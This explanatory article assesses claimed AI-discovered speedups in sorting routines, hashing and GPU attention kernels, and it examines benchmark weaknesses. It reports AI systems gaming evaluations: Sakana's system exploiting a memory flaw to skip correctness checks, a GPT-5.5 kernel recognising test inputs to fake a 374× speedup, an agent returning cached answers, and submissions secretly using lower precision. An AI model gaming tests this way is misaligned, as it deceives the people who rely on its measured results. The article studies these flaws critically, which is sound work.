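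Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the AlphaDev swap move. It reduces sort three from 18 instructions to 17, and a sort-five network allows several such savings. AlphaDev found a sort-five routine with 42 instructions instead of 46, but it did not improve on the 28 instructions for sort four. A similar shortcut, the copy move, saves one instruction in sort eight.

An older method could also have found the shorter routines. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a superoptimizer that changes programs at random and usually keeps the changes that help. It failed when it started from an empty program, but when given a good sorting network to start from, it found routines for sorting three, four and five numbers that were as short as AlphaDev's, and used less computing. AlphaDev's advantage was clearer on routines with branches.

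### What the timings measured

The team translated its routines into C++ for libc++ and timed them against the library's existing code. The announcement by Mankowitz and Michi (2023), *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, gives the gains as up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Detailed figures for one processor type, Intel's Skylake, appear in *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI:

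| Numbers to sort | Old libc++ (ns) | With AlphaDev's routines (ns) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 | 2.18 | 2.2× |
| 4 | 5.43 | 1.96 | 2.8× |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 3.4× |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.1× |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 1.01× |

The article presents these as times for the whole sort, but they must be times per number, because no processor core can sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. Another libc++ patch from 2022 reports almost the same figures for the old code, and *Replaces std::sort by Bitset sorting algorithm* (Hwang, 2021), by a contributor to the library, gives times per element for arrays of this size. Sorting five numbers therefore took about 10 nanoseconds instead of 34, and sorting 262,144 took about 15.9 milliseconds instead of 16.1.

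The 70% in the headline is a reduction in running time, from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds. Measured by speed instead, the new routine is 240% faster. The 1.7% presumably comes from a different processor or number type, since the tests also covered AMD and ARM processors and three number types.

### Why the gain shrinks in a full sort

The sort function in libc++ is a version of quicksort. It chooses one number as a pivot, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, and repeats this on each side until the pieces are short. Reducing an array of 262,144 numbers to pieces of 16 takes about 14 rounds of halving, and the program compares every number with a pivot in each round.

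The small sorts do little of the work in this process. At the time of AlphaDev's patch, libc++ finished pieces of up to 30 simple numbers with insertion sort, which takes the numbers one by one and slides each into place. It used the special routines only for pieces of three, four or five numbers. The library also uses sort three to choose pivots, but only a few times per piece, while partitioning touches every number in the piece. By Amdahl's law, if making these routines two to three times as fast gained only 1%, they had taken up less than 2% of the running time.

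The largest possible saving was therefore in the partitioning step, and people had already found a way to speed it up. A good pivot splits a piece in half, so the processor mispredicts the results of about half the comparisons with it. Stefan Edelkamp and Armin Weiß's BlockQuickSort avoids these predictions by comparing a block of numbers with the pivot, recording the results as a string of bits, and only then swapping the numbers on the wrong side.

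Google engineer Nilay Vaish added BlockQuickSort to libc++. In *Modify std::sort* (Vaish, 2022), the time per number for sorting 262,144 random 32-bit integers fell from 62.6 to 30.1 nanoseconds. The saving per number was over 50 times what AlphaDev's routines saved on an array of the same size. For arrays of four numbers, the gain was only 2%. On arrays that were already sorted, the new code was 45% slower, a drawback that AlphaDev's routines don't have.

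### How much the saved instruction contributes

DeepMind compared the instruction counts of AlphaDev's routines with those of sorting networks, which have no branches. The timings in the table, however, are relative to the old libc++ code, which branched after each comparison. On random numbers, the processor often mispredicted those branches.

The sort-four results separate the effect of removing branches from the effect of shortening the program. AlphaDev's routine has 28 instructions, as many as the best human network, but ran 2.8 times as fast as the old code. Almost all of that gain must come from removing the branches. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move, but don't say how much each contributed.

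More than a year before the paper appeared, Kutenin, who worked on the new sort at Google, said of deleting the instruction that "you are not likely to see anything in the benchmarks". The instruction only copies one register into another, which modern processors do alongside other work. He attributed the 2–3% gains on integer benchmarks mostly to the switch to branchless code.

Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, used sorting networks as the base case of quicksort and found significant speedups. Based on the number of comparisons and swaps, they expected no real advantage. The gain came from conditional moves and from the processor's ability to run several instructions at once.

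DeepMind's paper also has a fairer test of what the search adds, using routines that sort *up to* three, four or five numbers. The human versions check the length of the input and then run the matching sorting network, so both sides have branchless cores. When AlphaDev optimized for short programs, it cut the instruction count for up to five numbers from 115 to 63. When it optimized for speed, its programs took 4% to 6% less time than the human ones. For each program, the team used the fifth percentile of measurements from 100 machines, because most disturbances make a program slower. The gain of around 5% over good human code is a more realistic measure of the discovery than 70%.

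### Shorter and faster rivals

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a proof, by exhaustive search, that no program for sort three has fewer than 17 instructions. Within weeks, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It turns the results of three comparisons into an index, then uses a small table to look up where each number belongs. Both programs break the rules of AlphaDev's game. The loop breaks the rule that a program may read and write each memory location only once, and the second program uses processor instructions that the game doesn't include. The proof may still hold for programs within those limits.

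Neri timed AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine against the ordinary three-comparator network, which he wrote in plain C++ and which compilers turn into 18 instructions. He drew the inputs at random from the 13 possible orders of three values, counting ties. AlphaDev's routine took 7% to 29% longer on an AMD and an Intel processor, with two compilers each. Neri thinks somebody had very likely written his version before. His timings may not apply to libc++, because he tested DeepMind's published assembly code and libc++ contains a C++ translation, which a compiler can arrange differently.

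The company mimicry gave up comparators altogether in *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023). Its fastest routine for four numbers uses vector instructions, also called SIMD instructions:

1. Load all four numbers into one wide register.
2. Compare all six pairs with two vector comparisons.
3. Combine the six yes-or-no results into a number from 0 to 63.
4. Use that number to pick one of 64 prepared rearrangements from a table.
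5. Apply the rearrangement with a single shuffle instruction and store the result.

This takes 12 instructions. Engineers chose the approach, and a search tool helped them find the instruction sequences, so the result is partly machine-discovered. The company timed two billion random sorts on each of four Intel and AMD processors. These are average times in nanoseconds, this time for the whole sort:

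| Routine | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Old libc++ | 10.07 | 11.00 |
| AlphaDev | 1.88 | 2.62 |
| mimicry, ordinary instructions, unsigned numbers | 1.43 | 2.10 |
| mimicry, vector instructions | 1.63 | 1.09 |

The vector version for three numbers was slower than AlphaDev's on one AMD processor, which handles partly filled registers badly. The table of rearrangements also takes up a kilobyte. It stays in the cache during a benchmark that only sorts, but a larger program might have to fetch it from slower memory.

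These tests, run by outsiders, also confirm that AlphaDev's routines are four to five times as fast as the old libc++ code on small inputs. Neri's tests show no such advantage over a plain sorting network. The speedup over the replaced code is therefore "confirmed", but the swap move, the part that the machine discovered, remains "paper only".

For long arrays, the strongest alternatives use vector instructions throughout. Daniel J. Bernstein's djbsort runs sorting networks in which each step compares many pairs of numbers at once, and Google's vqsort applies vector instructions to quicksort's partitioning. Both speed up the main part of the job, which AlphaDev's routines do not change. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that libc++ had no explicit vector sort when they worked on it. Hwang, who also co-wrote the AlphaDev paper, had measured the possible gain from vector instructions in 2021.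 His block-based partitioning, which the compiler turned into vector instructions, took 15 nanoseconds per number on about 256,000 64-bit integers, compared with 24 for the well-regarded pdqsort.

Weak baselines can make the small routines look better than they are. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, added these routines to textbook versions of two sorting methods on an AMD processor. Merge sort, which repeatedly splits an array in half and merges the sorted halves, became 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Quicksort on random arrays gained at most 25%, and usually almost nothing. The textbook versions split arrays down to single numbers, which serious libraries don't do, and the study didn't compare the routines with an ordinary sorting network in the same place.

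One of its results is also hard to explain. Merge sort ran nearly twice as fast on arrays of 10,000 numbers when it used only the routines for six, seven and eight numbers. But repeatedly halving 10,000 gives pieces of 9 or 10 and then of 4 or 5, so the published pseudocode would never call those routines. Either the code Aly and colleagues tested differs from the pseudocode, or something else caused the speedup.

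### From the patch to the current library

AlphaDev's routines entered libc++ on April 8, 2022, 14 months before DeepMind announced them (Klauser, 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*). The library uses a sort-five routine with 43 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's shortest, because the longer version made for more efficient C++ code.

The machine-discovered sorting routines are still in LLVM's source code, in a simplified form. A version that includes changes from January 2025 uses the swap move once in sort three and three times in sort five. Sort four is an ordinary five-comparator network. The library uses insertion sort for pieces of 6 to 23 numbers and calls sort three up to four times to choose each pivot.

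The branchless routines run only when a program sorts built-in number types in plain ascending or descending order. Sorts of text, records or custom orderings, which make up a lot of real sorting, use older code with branches. According to Kutenin, one of the most frequent sort calls at Google puts the fields of a message in order. It uses the older code because it sorts pointers to field descriptions with its own comparison function. DeepMind's estimate that programs call the new routines trillions of times a day may be right, but it doesn't measure the time saved.

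Vaish committed BlockQuickSort to the library in December 2022, but the maintainers removed it from the LLVM 16 release because it left out some safety checks. Without them, programs with inconsistent comparison functions could read past the end of an array. The current source includes BlockQuickSort for plain numbers. In 2024 the maintainers undid a simplification of the sort code because it slowed down small inputs. They restored the simplification a month later because it fixed a slowdown on larger inputs, according to LLVM's change log.

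AlphaDev's small sorts count as "deployed" under the four grades, with the reservation that DeepMind did not report how much time or energy they saved in any working program. They run in production, and benchmarks show a gain. The best available estimate of the saving is the 1% to 2% on long arrays of plain numbers, most of which a hand-written sorting network would also have delivered.

### Hashing and decoding

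A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that determines where a program stores the matching data, so that it can find the data later without searching. Mankowitz and Michi also report that AlphaDev found a 30% faster version of the part of a widely used hash function that handles keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library, in 2023.

The evidence for hashing is weaker than for sorting. The announcement doesn't name the processor or the exact baseline, or make clear whether "30% faster" means less time or more keys per second. The gain applies only to one range of key lengths and only to computing the hash. A lookup also has to fetch the entry from memory and compare keys, so the whole lookup speeds up by less than 30%.

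Correctness is also a looser requirement for hashing than for sorting. A sorted list is either right or wrong, but a valid hash function can still send too many keys to the same place, which slows down lookups. Timing the function alone would miss this, so a convincing test would time whole hash tables with realistic keys. The hash function is in production, but the only published figure for its speedup comes from its discoverers, so the evidence for that speedup rates only as "timed".

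AlphaDev also found a faster version of VarInt, a routine that unpacks whole numbers in protocol buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The format packs these numbers into as few bytes as possible. On inputs with a single value, AlphaDev's fastest version took about a third of the time of the human one. Its shortest version had 27 instructions instead of 31, so program length explains little of the gain. Mankowitz and colleagues describe the new routine as branchless, which again suggests that the human version spent most of its time on the processor's wrong guesses about branches. This result also gets the grade "timed".

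## Timing tests of GPU kernels

AlphaDev's routines save only about 1% on long arrays because a sort spends most of its time in other code. GPU kernels are a better target, since large AI models spend most of their running time in a few of them. Several groups have used AI to rewrite the kernel for *attention*, the step in which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. The average gains over the fastest existing kernels are about 10% or less. Much larger reported gains usually come from comparisons with slower kernels, a few favorable inputs or faulty tests.

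### What an attention kernel does

For each token in a text, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The kernel multiplies each query by the keys of the other tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form this is

O = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Softmax is the function that turns scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Models run many copies of this step, called heads, side by side.

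A text of 32,768 tokens has about 1.1 billion scores per head, which occupy about 2 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. A simple kernel writes them all to main memory and reads them back, so it spends much of its time on memory traffic. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this traffic by tiling. It cuts the keys and values into blocks, computes the scores for one block at a time on the chip, and adds that block's share to the output.

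Softmax is harder to compute in blocks because each weight depends on all the scores in its row. For each query, the kernel keeps a running total of the exponentials and the largest score so far, m. It uses e^(s − m) instead of e^s to keep the numbers small. Suppose the largest score is 2 in the first block and 5 in the second. The output and total so far used m = 2, so the kernel multiplies both by e^(2 − 5), or about 0.05, before it adds the second block. After the last block, it divides the output by the total.

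Most of the arithmetic is in the two matrix products, but GPUs have special units that do those very fast, so the kernel's speed depends heavily on how well the other steps keep up. A GPU has many processors (132 on Nvidia's H100), each of which runs groups of 32 threads called warps. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the newest kernels each warp has one job. Some start the matrix products, some compute softmax, some rescale the output when m changes, and others move data. Whenever one warp has to wait for another, part of the chip is idle. The right balance between these jobs differs between chip generations, so experts spent months writing FlashAttention-4 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Its predecessor, FlashAttention-3, is for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

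### AlphaEvolve's 32%

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. Google wrote this version of the kernel in Pallas, its kernel language, and its XLA compiler translated it into low-level GPU code, which AlphaEvolve edited. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speedup for one configuration, used by a model that Google runs at large scale. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. AlphaEvolve tested every change on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

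The baseline was therefore the compiler's output. Novikov and colleagues describe it as already highly optimized, but they didn't time it against the hand-written FlashAttention kernels or Nvidia's library. The search could also specialize in one configuration, while a compiler has to handle all of them. The paper doesn't name the GPU, give running times, or make clear whether "32%" means 32% less time or 32% more speed. It reports that Google deployed AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and a kernel for training Gemini, but not this one. The grade is "timed", with a baseline of unknown strength.

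### A scheduling rule for short texts

A model generates text one token at a time, and a single attention step may be too small to keep all of a GPU's processors busy. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has 64 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so when it is spread over eight GPUs, each GPU has eight query heads and one set of keys and values. FlashAttention-3 can divide such a job by splitting the stored keys among several processors and combining the partial results. But a fixed rule prevented splitting for texts of up to 512 tokens, so the kernel could launch as few as eight blocks of work on a chip with 132 processors.

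Llopart Font, Hernando and España-Bonet (2026, *Sequence-Aware Split Heuristic*) found this problem with OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. The search could change three scheduling settings, including the number of splits. Its best rules split short texts 12 or 16 ways. The researchers kept the idea but wrote a much narrower rule by hand, which splits the work three ways if the text has 385 to 512 tokens and there are fewer than four tiles of work.

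On an H100, the time for a 512-token text fell from 13.72 to 11.37 microseconds with one key-value head and from 13.52 to 10.93 with two, making the kernel 1.21 and 1.24 times as fast. Times for the other 16 shapes in the main test didn't change, and none of the 160 shapes in a wider test became more than 1% slower. Llopart Font and colleagues call the gain a 21–24% reduction in execution time, but the times fell by 17–19%. The gain also requires software that prepares the scheduling data in advance, as some serving programs do. Without such software, the kernel is at most 1.05 times as fast as before.

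The old kernel took 13.60 microseconds for 384 tokens but 11.99 for 2,048, because it was allowed to split the longer text. Texts of fewer than 385 tokens could therefore probably be processed faster too, but the final rule does not make use of this.

The saving for a whole model is small. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so saving 2.35 microseconds in each saves 0.19 milliseconds per token. Just reading the model's 140 gigabytes of weights from the memory of eight H100s takes at least 5 milliseconds. The new rule can therefore save at most about 4% of the time per token, and only while the text is between 385 and 512 tokens long. This result is also "timed", although the code is public and anyone with an H100 can repeat the test.

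### Nvidia's search on Blackwell chips

Chen and colleagues at Nvidia built AVO, an evolutionary system that runs a coding agent instead of asking a language model for one edit at a time. The agent can read manuals and earlier versions, test its changes and fix its mistakes. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and had the source code of FlashAttention-4. In seven days on a B200, it explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions of the kernel.

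Its changes concern details that take experts a long time to get right:

- The largest gain came from removing a branch. The kernel had checked whether m had changed and skipped the rescaling if not. The new version always computes the factor and uses 1 where nothing has changed. That made attention 8.1% faster when every token can look at every other. In *causal* attention, where tokens can look only at earlier ones, as in most language models, the gain was 1.6%.
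- A smaller gain came from redistributing registers. Each processor has 2,048 to share among its warps. Like FlashAttention-4, the kernel gave 192 to each of the eight softmax warps, 80 to each of the four rescaling warps and 48 to each of the other four. The rescaling warps ran short and had to keep some numbers in slower memory. The agent took eight registers from each softmax warp and gave eight to each of the others, which made non-causal attention 2.1% faster.

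The search scored its candidates on eight shapes, covering four text lengths from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, each with and without the causal restriction. On the causal shapes, the final kernel was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's closed-source library. On the shorter non-causal shapes, the differences were within measurement noise.

The team then timed the kernel on 80 shapes, most of which the search hadn't used. It was on average 3.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 10% faster than cuDNN. It was faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74 of the shapes and faster than cuDNN on 68. The lead over cuDNN grew because the new shapes included large batches of very long texts, where cuDNN was more than 20% slower. The agent took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel for models whose query heads share keys and values. That version was on average 2.5% faster than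 FlashAttention-4 and 7.1% faster than cuDNN.

AVO's kernel gets the grade "timed". The baselines are among the strongest available, and Nvidia had little reason to make its own library look slow. The 3% average over FlashAttention-4 is a better summary than the 10.5% in the paper's abstract, because the 10.5% is the best result on a shape the search was tuned for.

### KernelSeek's drop-in kernels

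In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), Oliaro, Lee and colleagues at Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University combined a coding agent with a person who mostly gave short instructions and asked questions. Their system, KernelSeek, started from slow kernels and produced a new kernel for each of two GPU types, Hopper and Blackwell. Both new kernels have the same interface as the attention kernel in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, so they can replace it directly. The agents wrote all 13,800 lines of code, and people sent 162 messages.

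Some of the important gains came from code outside the kernel. KernelSeek had reported that it had reached the limit for a group of shapes. When a person asked why FlashAttention-3 could go faster under the same rules, the agent profiled the code that launches the kernel and found a needless step that took 2 to 5 microseconds per call. Removing that step raised the average speed on a test of 26 shapes from 1.02 to 1.13 times that of FlashAttention-3. An agent with more built-in tools but no human questions reached only about half the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same test. The comparison used one run of each agent, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related task.

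The final test had 182 shapes for the H200 and 124 for the B200. The table gives average speed relative to FlashAttention and relative to the fastest rival on each shape, including cuDNN:

| Shapes | H200, vs. FlashAttention-3 | H200, vs. fastest rival | B200, vs. FlashAttention-4 | B200, vs. fastest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention's own tests | 1.22× | 1.14× | 1.44× | 1.09× |
| Unusual masks and boundary cases | 1.55× | 1.31× | 2.02× | 1.42× |
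| Sweeps like those in research papers | 1.01× | 0.99× | 1.30× | 0.92× |
| Shapes from production | 1.10× | 1.08× | 1.10× | 1.02× |
| All | 1.16× | 1.10× | 1.46× | 1.07× |

On the B200, KernelSeek's headline speedup of 1.46× falls to 1.07× when its kernel is compared with the fastest rival on each shape, which is cuDNN on 92 of the 124 shapes. The kernel matches or beats the fastest rival on only 63 shapes. The largest speedups are on very short jobs, where launching the old kernel takes much of the time. On the H200, the new kernel does worst when reading prompts with 8-bit numbers, running at 0.67 times the speed of FlashAttention-3.

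Production shapes matter most to users, but the test included only ten for the H200 and eight for the B200. The kernels are public, so outsiders can check the timings, but for now the grade is "timed". The kernels' designs closely follow FlashAttention's, with specialized warps and overlapping stages, so although they are new programs, it is less clear that they contain new algorithms.

### Weak baselines and favorable chips

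Gains are usually larger where experts have spent less time on the baseline. For triangle attention, a step in the protein-folding program AlphaFold, the kernel written by AVO's agent was only about 5% faster than Nvidia's own library. Its kernel for GatedDeltaNet, a newer kind of attention, was up to 4.1 times as fast as the open-source library Flash Linear Attention. *CAKE* (2026) reports an average speedup of 2.05× on six shapes over the official kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, another recent design. These gains are useful to people who run the newer models, but they mostly reflect how much room for improvement remained in the human-written kernels.

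Many studies use PyTorch as the baseline in its default "eager" mode, which runs each operation separately as soon as the program reaches it. A kernel that merges several operations avoids writing intermediate results to memory, so it can easily beat this baseline even if it is no faster than kernels written by specialists.

A kernel's speedup also depends on the chip, so a speedup on one machine is weak evidence about another. *KernelBenchX* (2026) timed the same AI-written kernels on several machines and found that a kernel's best speedup was typically 2.15 times its worst, and 21.4 times in the most extreme case.

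### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary code search, could make common AI operations run 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. (CUDA is Nvidia's programming system for GPUs.) According to the abstract of the original paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the system improved 186 of 250 test tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× and speedups of 50× or more on some.

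Outsiders soon found that some of the kernels were bogus. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined them. Sakana apologized and acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Its statement, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, says the system had also found other exploits in the tasks.

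KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana used, had a flaw that illustrates how such an exploit can work. As *Kevin* (2025) explains, it went like this:

1. The test ran PyTorch's version of the operation, which left the correct answer in the GPU's memory.
2. The test then ran the AI's kernel, which could receive the same block of memory for its own answer.
3. If the kernel computed only part of the answer, the old numbers filled in the rest.
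4. The test compared the two answers, found that they matched and recorded a very short running time.

The fix was to run the AI's kernel first. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the extreme case, a kernel that does nothing, along with kernels that call an existing library and kernels that the program never uses.

Sakana published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025). Its new system had an average speedup of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49× after the researchers removed the flawed tasks. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50× to 120×. The median in the original paper was only 1.52×, so the exploits probably inflated the largest figures, which the announcement had relied on, much more than the typical one.

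Other tasks had flaws unrelated to memory. Some contained redundant steps that a kernel could skip, which made the baseline needlessly slow. In others, the correct outputs were tiny. If every correct output is about 0.000001 and the test tolerates errors of 0.00001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Each task also had only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass and still fail on others. Lange and colleagues built a stricter test with several configurations and starting values. On its tasks, their system's kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch on an H100. These gains get the grade "timed", but eager PyTorch is a weak baseline.

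A simple calculation exposes many false speedups. If the existing kernel already runs at 60% of the chip's peak rate, a new kernel that does the same arithmetic can be at most about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). A claimed 50× speedup then means the new kernel was measured against a much slower baseline, it does less work, or the test is broken.

Agents still exploit weaknesses in better tests. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), an agent's kernel for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast because it saved its first answer and returned it on every later call. The team then added explicit rules against such tricks to the agents' instructions. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of agent submissions as exploits, most often because they secretly computed at lower precision.

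A kernel that doesn't exploit its tests can still give wrong outputs. An early version of KernelSeek's Hopper kernel was correct on all 40 of its test shapes. When a person asked whether those covered the ways programs call the kernel, the agent ran a fuller set of 58 and found six failures. Outputs for two rarely used features were off by factors of about 100 and 500.

### From a kernel to a whole model

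By Amdahl's law, even a correct kernel with a real speedup may save little time in a whole model. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) gives the example of an operation that takes up 3% of the running time. Making it 1.235 times as fast cuts the model's running time by only 0.6%.

Some of the KernelSeek researchers had already measured this effect on a large scale. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five AI systems rewrite the 132 kernels used by 11 models, including language models, image generators and a protein-folding program. The systems included the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and two entries from a kernel-writing contest. The researchers ran all tests on a B200 and compared the new kernels with those that production software already uses.

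When the kernels were tested one at a time, four of the five systems achieved average speedups between 1.6× and 6.6×, depending on the system and on whether the kernel was a single operation or a whole layer. The researchers then put each system's winning kernels into the complete models and ran real requests. This made 110 combinations, because each system had produced two sets of kernels for each of the 11 models.

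Only 22 of the 110 kernels ran correctly without changes. Many of the others crashed on input shapes that the separate tests hadn't included, or conflicted with the compiler that production software uses. Some passed every separate test but still ruined the model's output. One set of kernels made an image generator produce pictures with texture but no content.

The 71 winning kernels for whole layers worked alone, but 26 gave wrong results when the smaller kernels inside them were also AI-written. In one image-recognition model, the speedup of a large component fell from 30.3× to 7.2×.

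After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the average speedup of whole models was between 0.96× and 1.25×, depending on the system and the set of kernels. The gains were largest where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time. The image-recognition model YOLOv10 ran up to 2.2 times as fast, and the protein-folding model OpenFold3 up to 1.7 times. Language models stayed within 6% of their speed with the production kernels.

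Scores on separate kernels were also a poor way to rank the systems. Claude Code matched or beat Kernel Design Agents, one of the contest entries, on every kind of kernel. But Kernel Design Agents, which runs the same Claude model with added planning and review, produced working kernels for all 11 models, while Claude Code's first set worked in only six. Their speedups were similar, at 1.13× and 1.09×.

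These results come from one type of chip and 11 models. Oliaro and colleagues left out evolutionary searches such as AlphaEvolve because they take much more computing and the strongest are not public. More intensive searches might do better. KernelSeek's attention kernels haven't yet been through the same test, but its developers list it as future work.

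## Success rates on benchmark suites

A benchmark suite is a list of tasks fixed before anyone tries them, so it gives a success rate, which announcements of single discoveries lack. That rate depends heavily on the baseline and on how strictly the suite checks correctness. On the best-known suite for GPU kernels, stricter rules changed the strongest model's average result from a 1.43× speedup to a slowdown.

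### KernelBench

KernelBench's main part has 250 tasks. In each, an AI system receives a short PyTorch program and must write a GPU kernel that produces the same output faster. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix product or softmax. Level 2 has 100 chains of several operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete models, many of them older networks such as ResNet. In the first tests, *KernelBench* (2025) found that models beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

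Scores have risen since, partly because of weaknesses in the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models from spring 2026 on the same tasks and corrected two more of these weaknesses.

One problem was that the original baseline did not turn on TF32, a PyTorch mode that rounds the inputs slightly so that 32-bit matrix products can run on the special units of recent Nvidia GPUs. A kernel that only called Nvidia's matrix library in this mode therefore looked much faster, although any PyTorch user can get the same speed by adding one line. Turning TF32 on made the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

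The other weakness was the test inputs, which were random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves such inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input without computing anything, for an apparent speedup of 374×. The corrected suite also tests each kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

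These are the corrected results for GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models:

| Level | Tasks | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Average speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single operations | 100 | 99% | 52% | 0.90× |
| 2, chains of operations | 97 | 99% | 65% | 0.85× |
| 3, complete models | 50 | 96% | 32% | 0.92× |

Zhang and colleagues dropped three Level 2 tasks because their correct output is always zero. On the remaining 247 tasks, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 131, or 53%, and the other models beat it on 40% to 51%. GPT-5.5's average speedup is still below 1× because its slowdowns were larger than its speedups. The stricter baseline had the larger effect on Level 2, where it alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×. On Level 1, the new inputs cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the stricter baseline accounted for the rest of the drop.

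The 53% is probably a low estimate for current systems. Each model wrote five kernels per task from a single prompt and couldn't time or debug them, and stronger models have come out since. But the test didn't penalize memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more GPU memory than PyTorch.

An agent that can time its own code does better on some kernels but not on all. Che and Peng (2026), in *KernelBrain*, describe a system at Microsoft that times many candidates quickly and saves careful measurements for the best ones. Quick screening makes sense because candidates differ so much: for one attention kernel, the fastest first-round candidate was 30.9 times as fast as the slowest. Che and Peng tried the system on six kernels on an A100, with GPT-5.4 writing the code. Their abstract gives a range of 0.88× to 6.72× relative to PyTorch, though some input sizes came out lower:

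- A grouped convolution ran 5.7 to 6.7 times as fast, a normalization step 2.5 to 2.8 times and softmax about 1.3 times.
- A matrix-vector product ran at 0.93 to 1.0 times PyTorch's speed, and a matrix product followed by two simple operations at 0.76 to 0.94 times.

The two kernels that showed no gain consist mostly of matrix arithmetic, which PyTorch already passes to Nvidia's library. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that most of the gains on the same kind of task disappeared when they used a stricter baseline.

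A kernel can also beat PyTorch and still be far slower than the best possible one. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates the least time that a GPU would need for each task if it merged all the operations and ran at its peak rate. Eager PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as this minimum on Level 1, 21.6 times on Level 2 and 54.6 times on Level 3. No real kernel will reach the minimum, but a 2× speedup on Level 3 probably leaves a lot of room for improvement.

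### SOL-ExecBench

Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* builds this minimum into the score. Its 235 tasks come from 124 current AI models and run on a B200 GPU. They consist of 94 single operations, 82 larger blocks, 33 kernels for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and 26 kernels from programs that serve language models. Most have about 16 input sizes. The evaluator compares each output with a reference program's output in several random trials, clears the GPU's cache before every timed run, and uses a language model to check the submitted code for cheating.

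The minimum time L is the larger of two numbers, the operations divided by the chip's peak rate and the bytes divided by its memory bandwidth. If the baseline takes time B and a new kernel takes T, the score is

S = 1 / (1 + (T − L)/(B − L)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the minimum time scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the minimum is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

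The baseline is stronger than KernelBench's. Nvidia had teams of AI agents optimize each reference program over several rounds and kept the fastest correct version. According to the paper, these versions have a median score of 0.732. If that score is relative to the original PyTorch programs, the agents closed about 63% of the gap to the minimum on a typical task. It can't be relative to the baseline, which would score 0.5 by definition.

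Two companies' systems have since beaten these baselines on most tasks. In April 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that its agents had beaten them on 63% of the tasks after three weeks of work. The title of its announcement, cited in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), gives the speedup as 38%. In May, *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), a post by the developer of a rival system, reported that the system had beaten the baselines on 90% of the tasks after one day, with code that was 2.24 times as fast on average.

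Nvidia's agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, while contestants may write low-level GPU code. Part of the 2.24× therefore comes from leaving PyTorch, which a human specialist would also have done. The baselines are comparable to strong work by a careful PyTorch user, but no GPU expert wrote them by hand. Both results come from the developers themselves, so they get the grade "timed".

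### Suites for other chips and for whole programs

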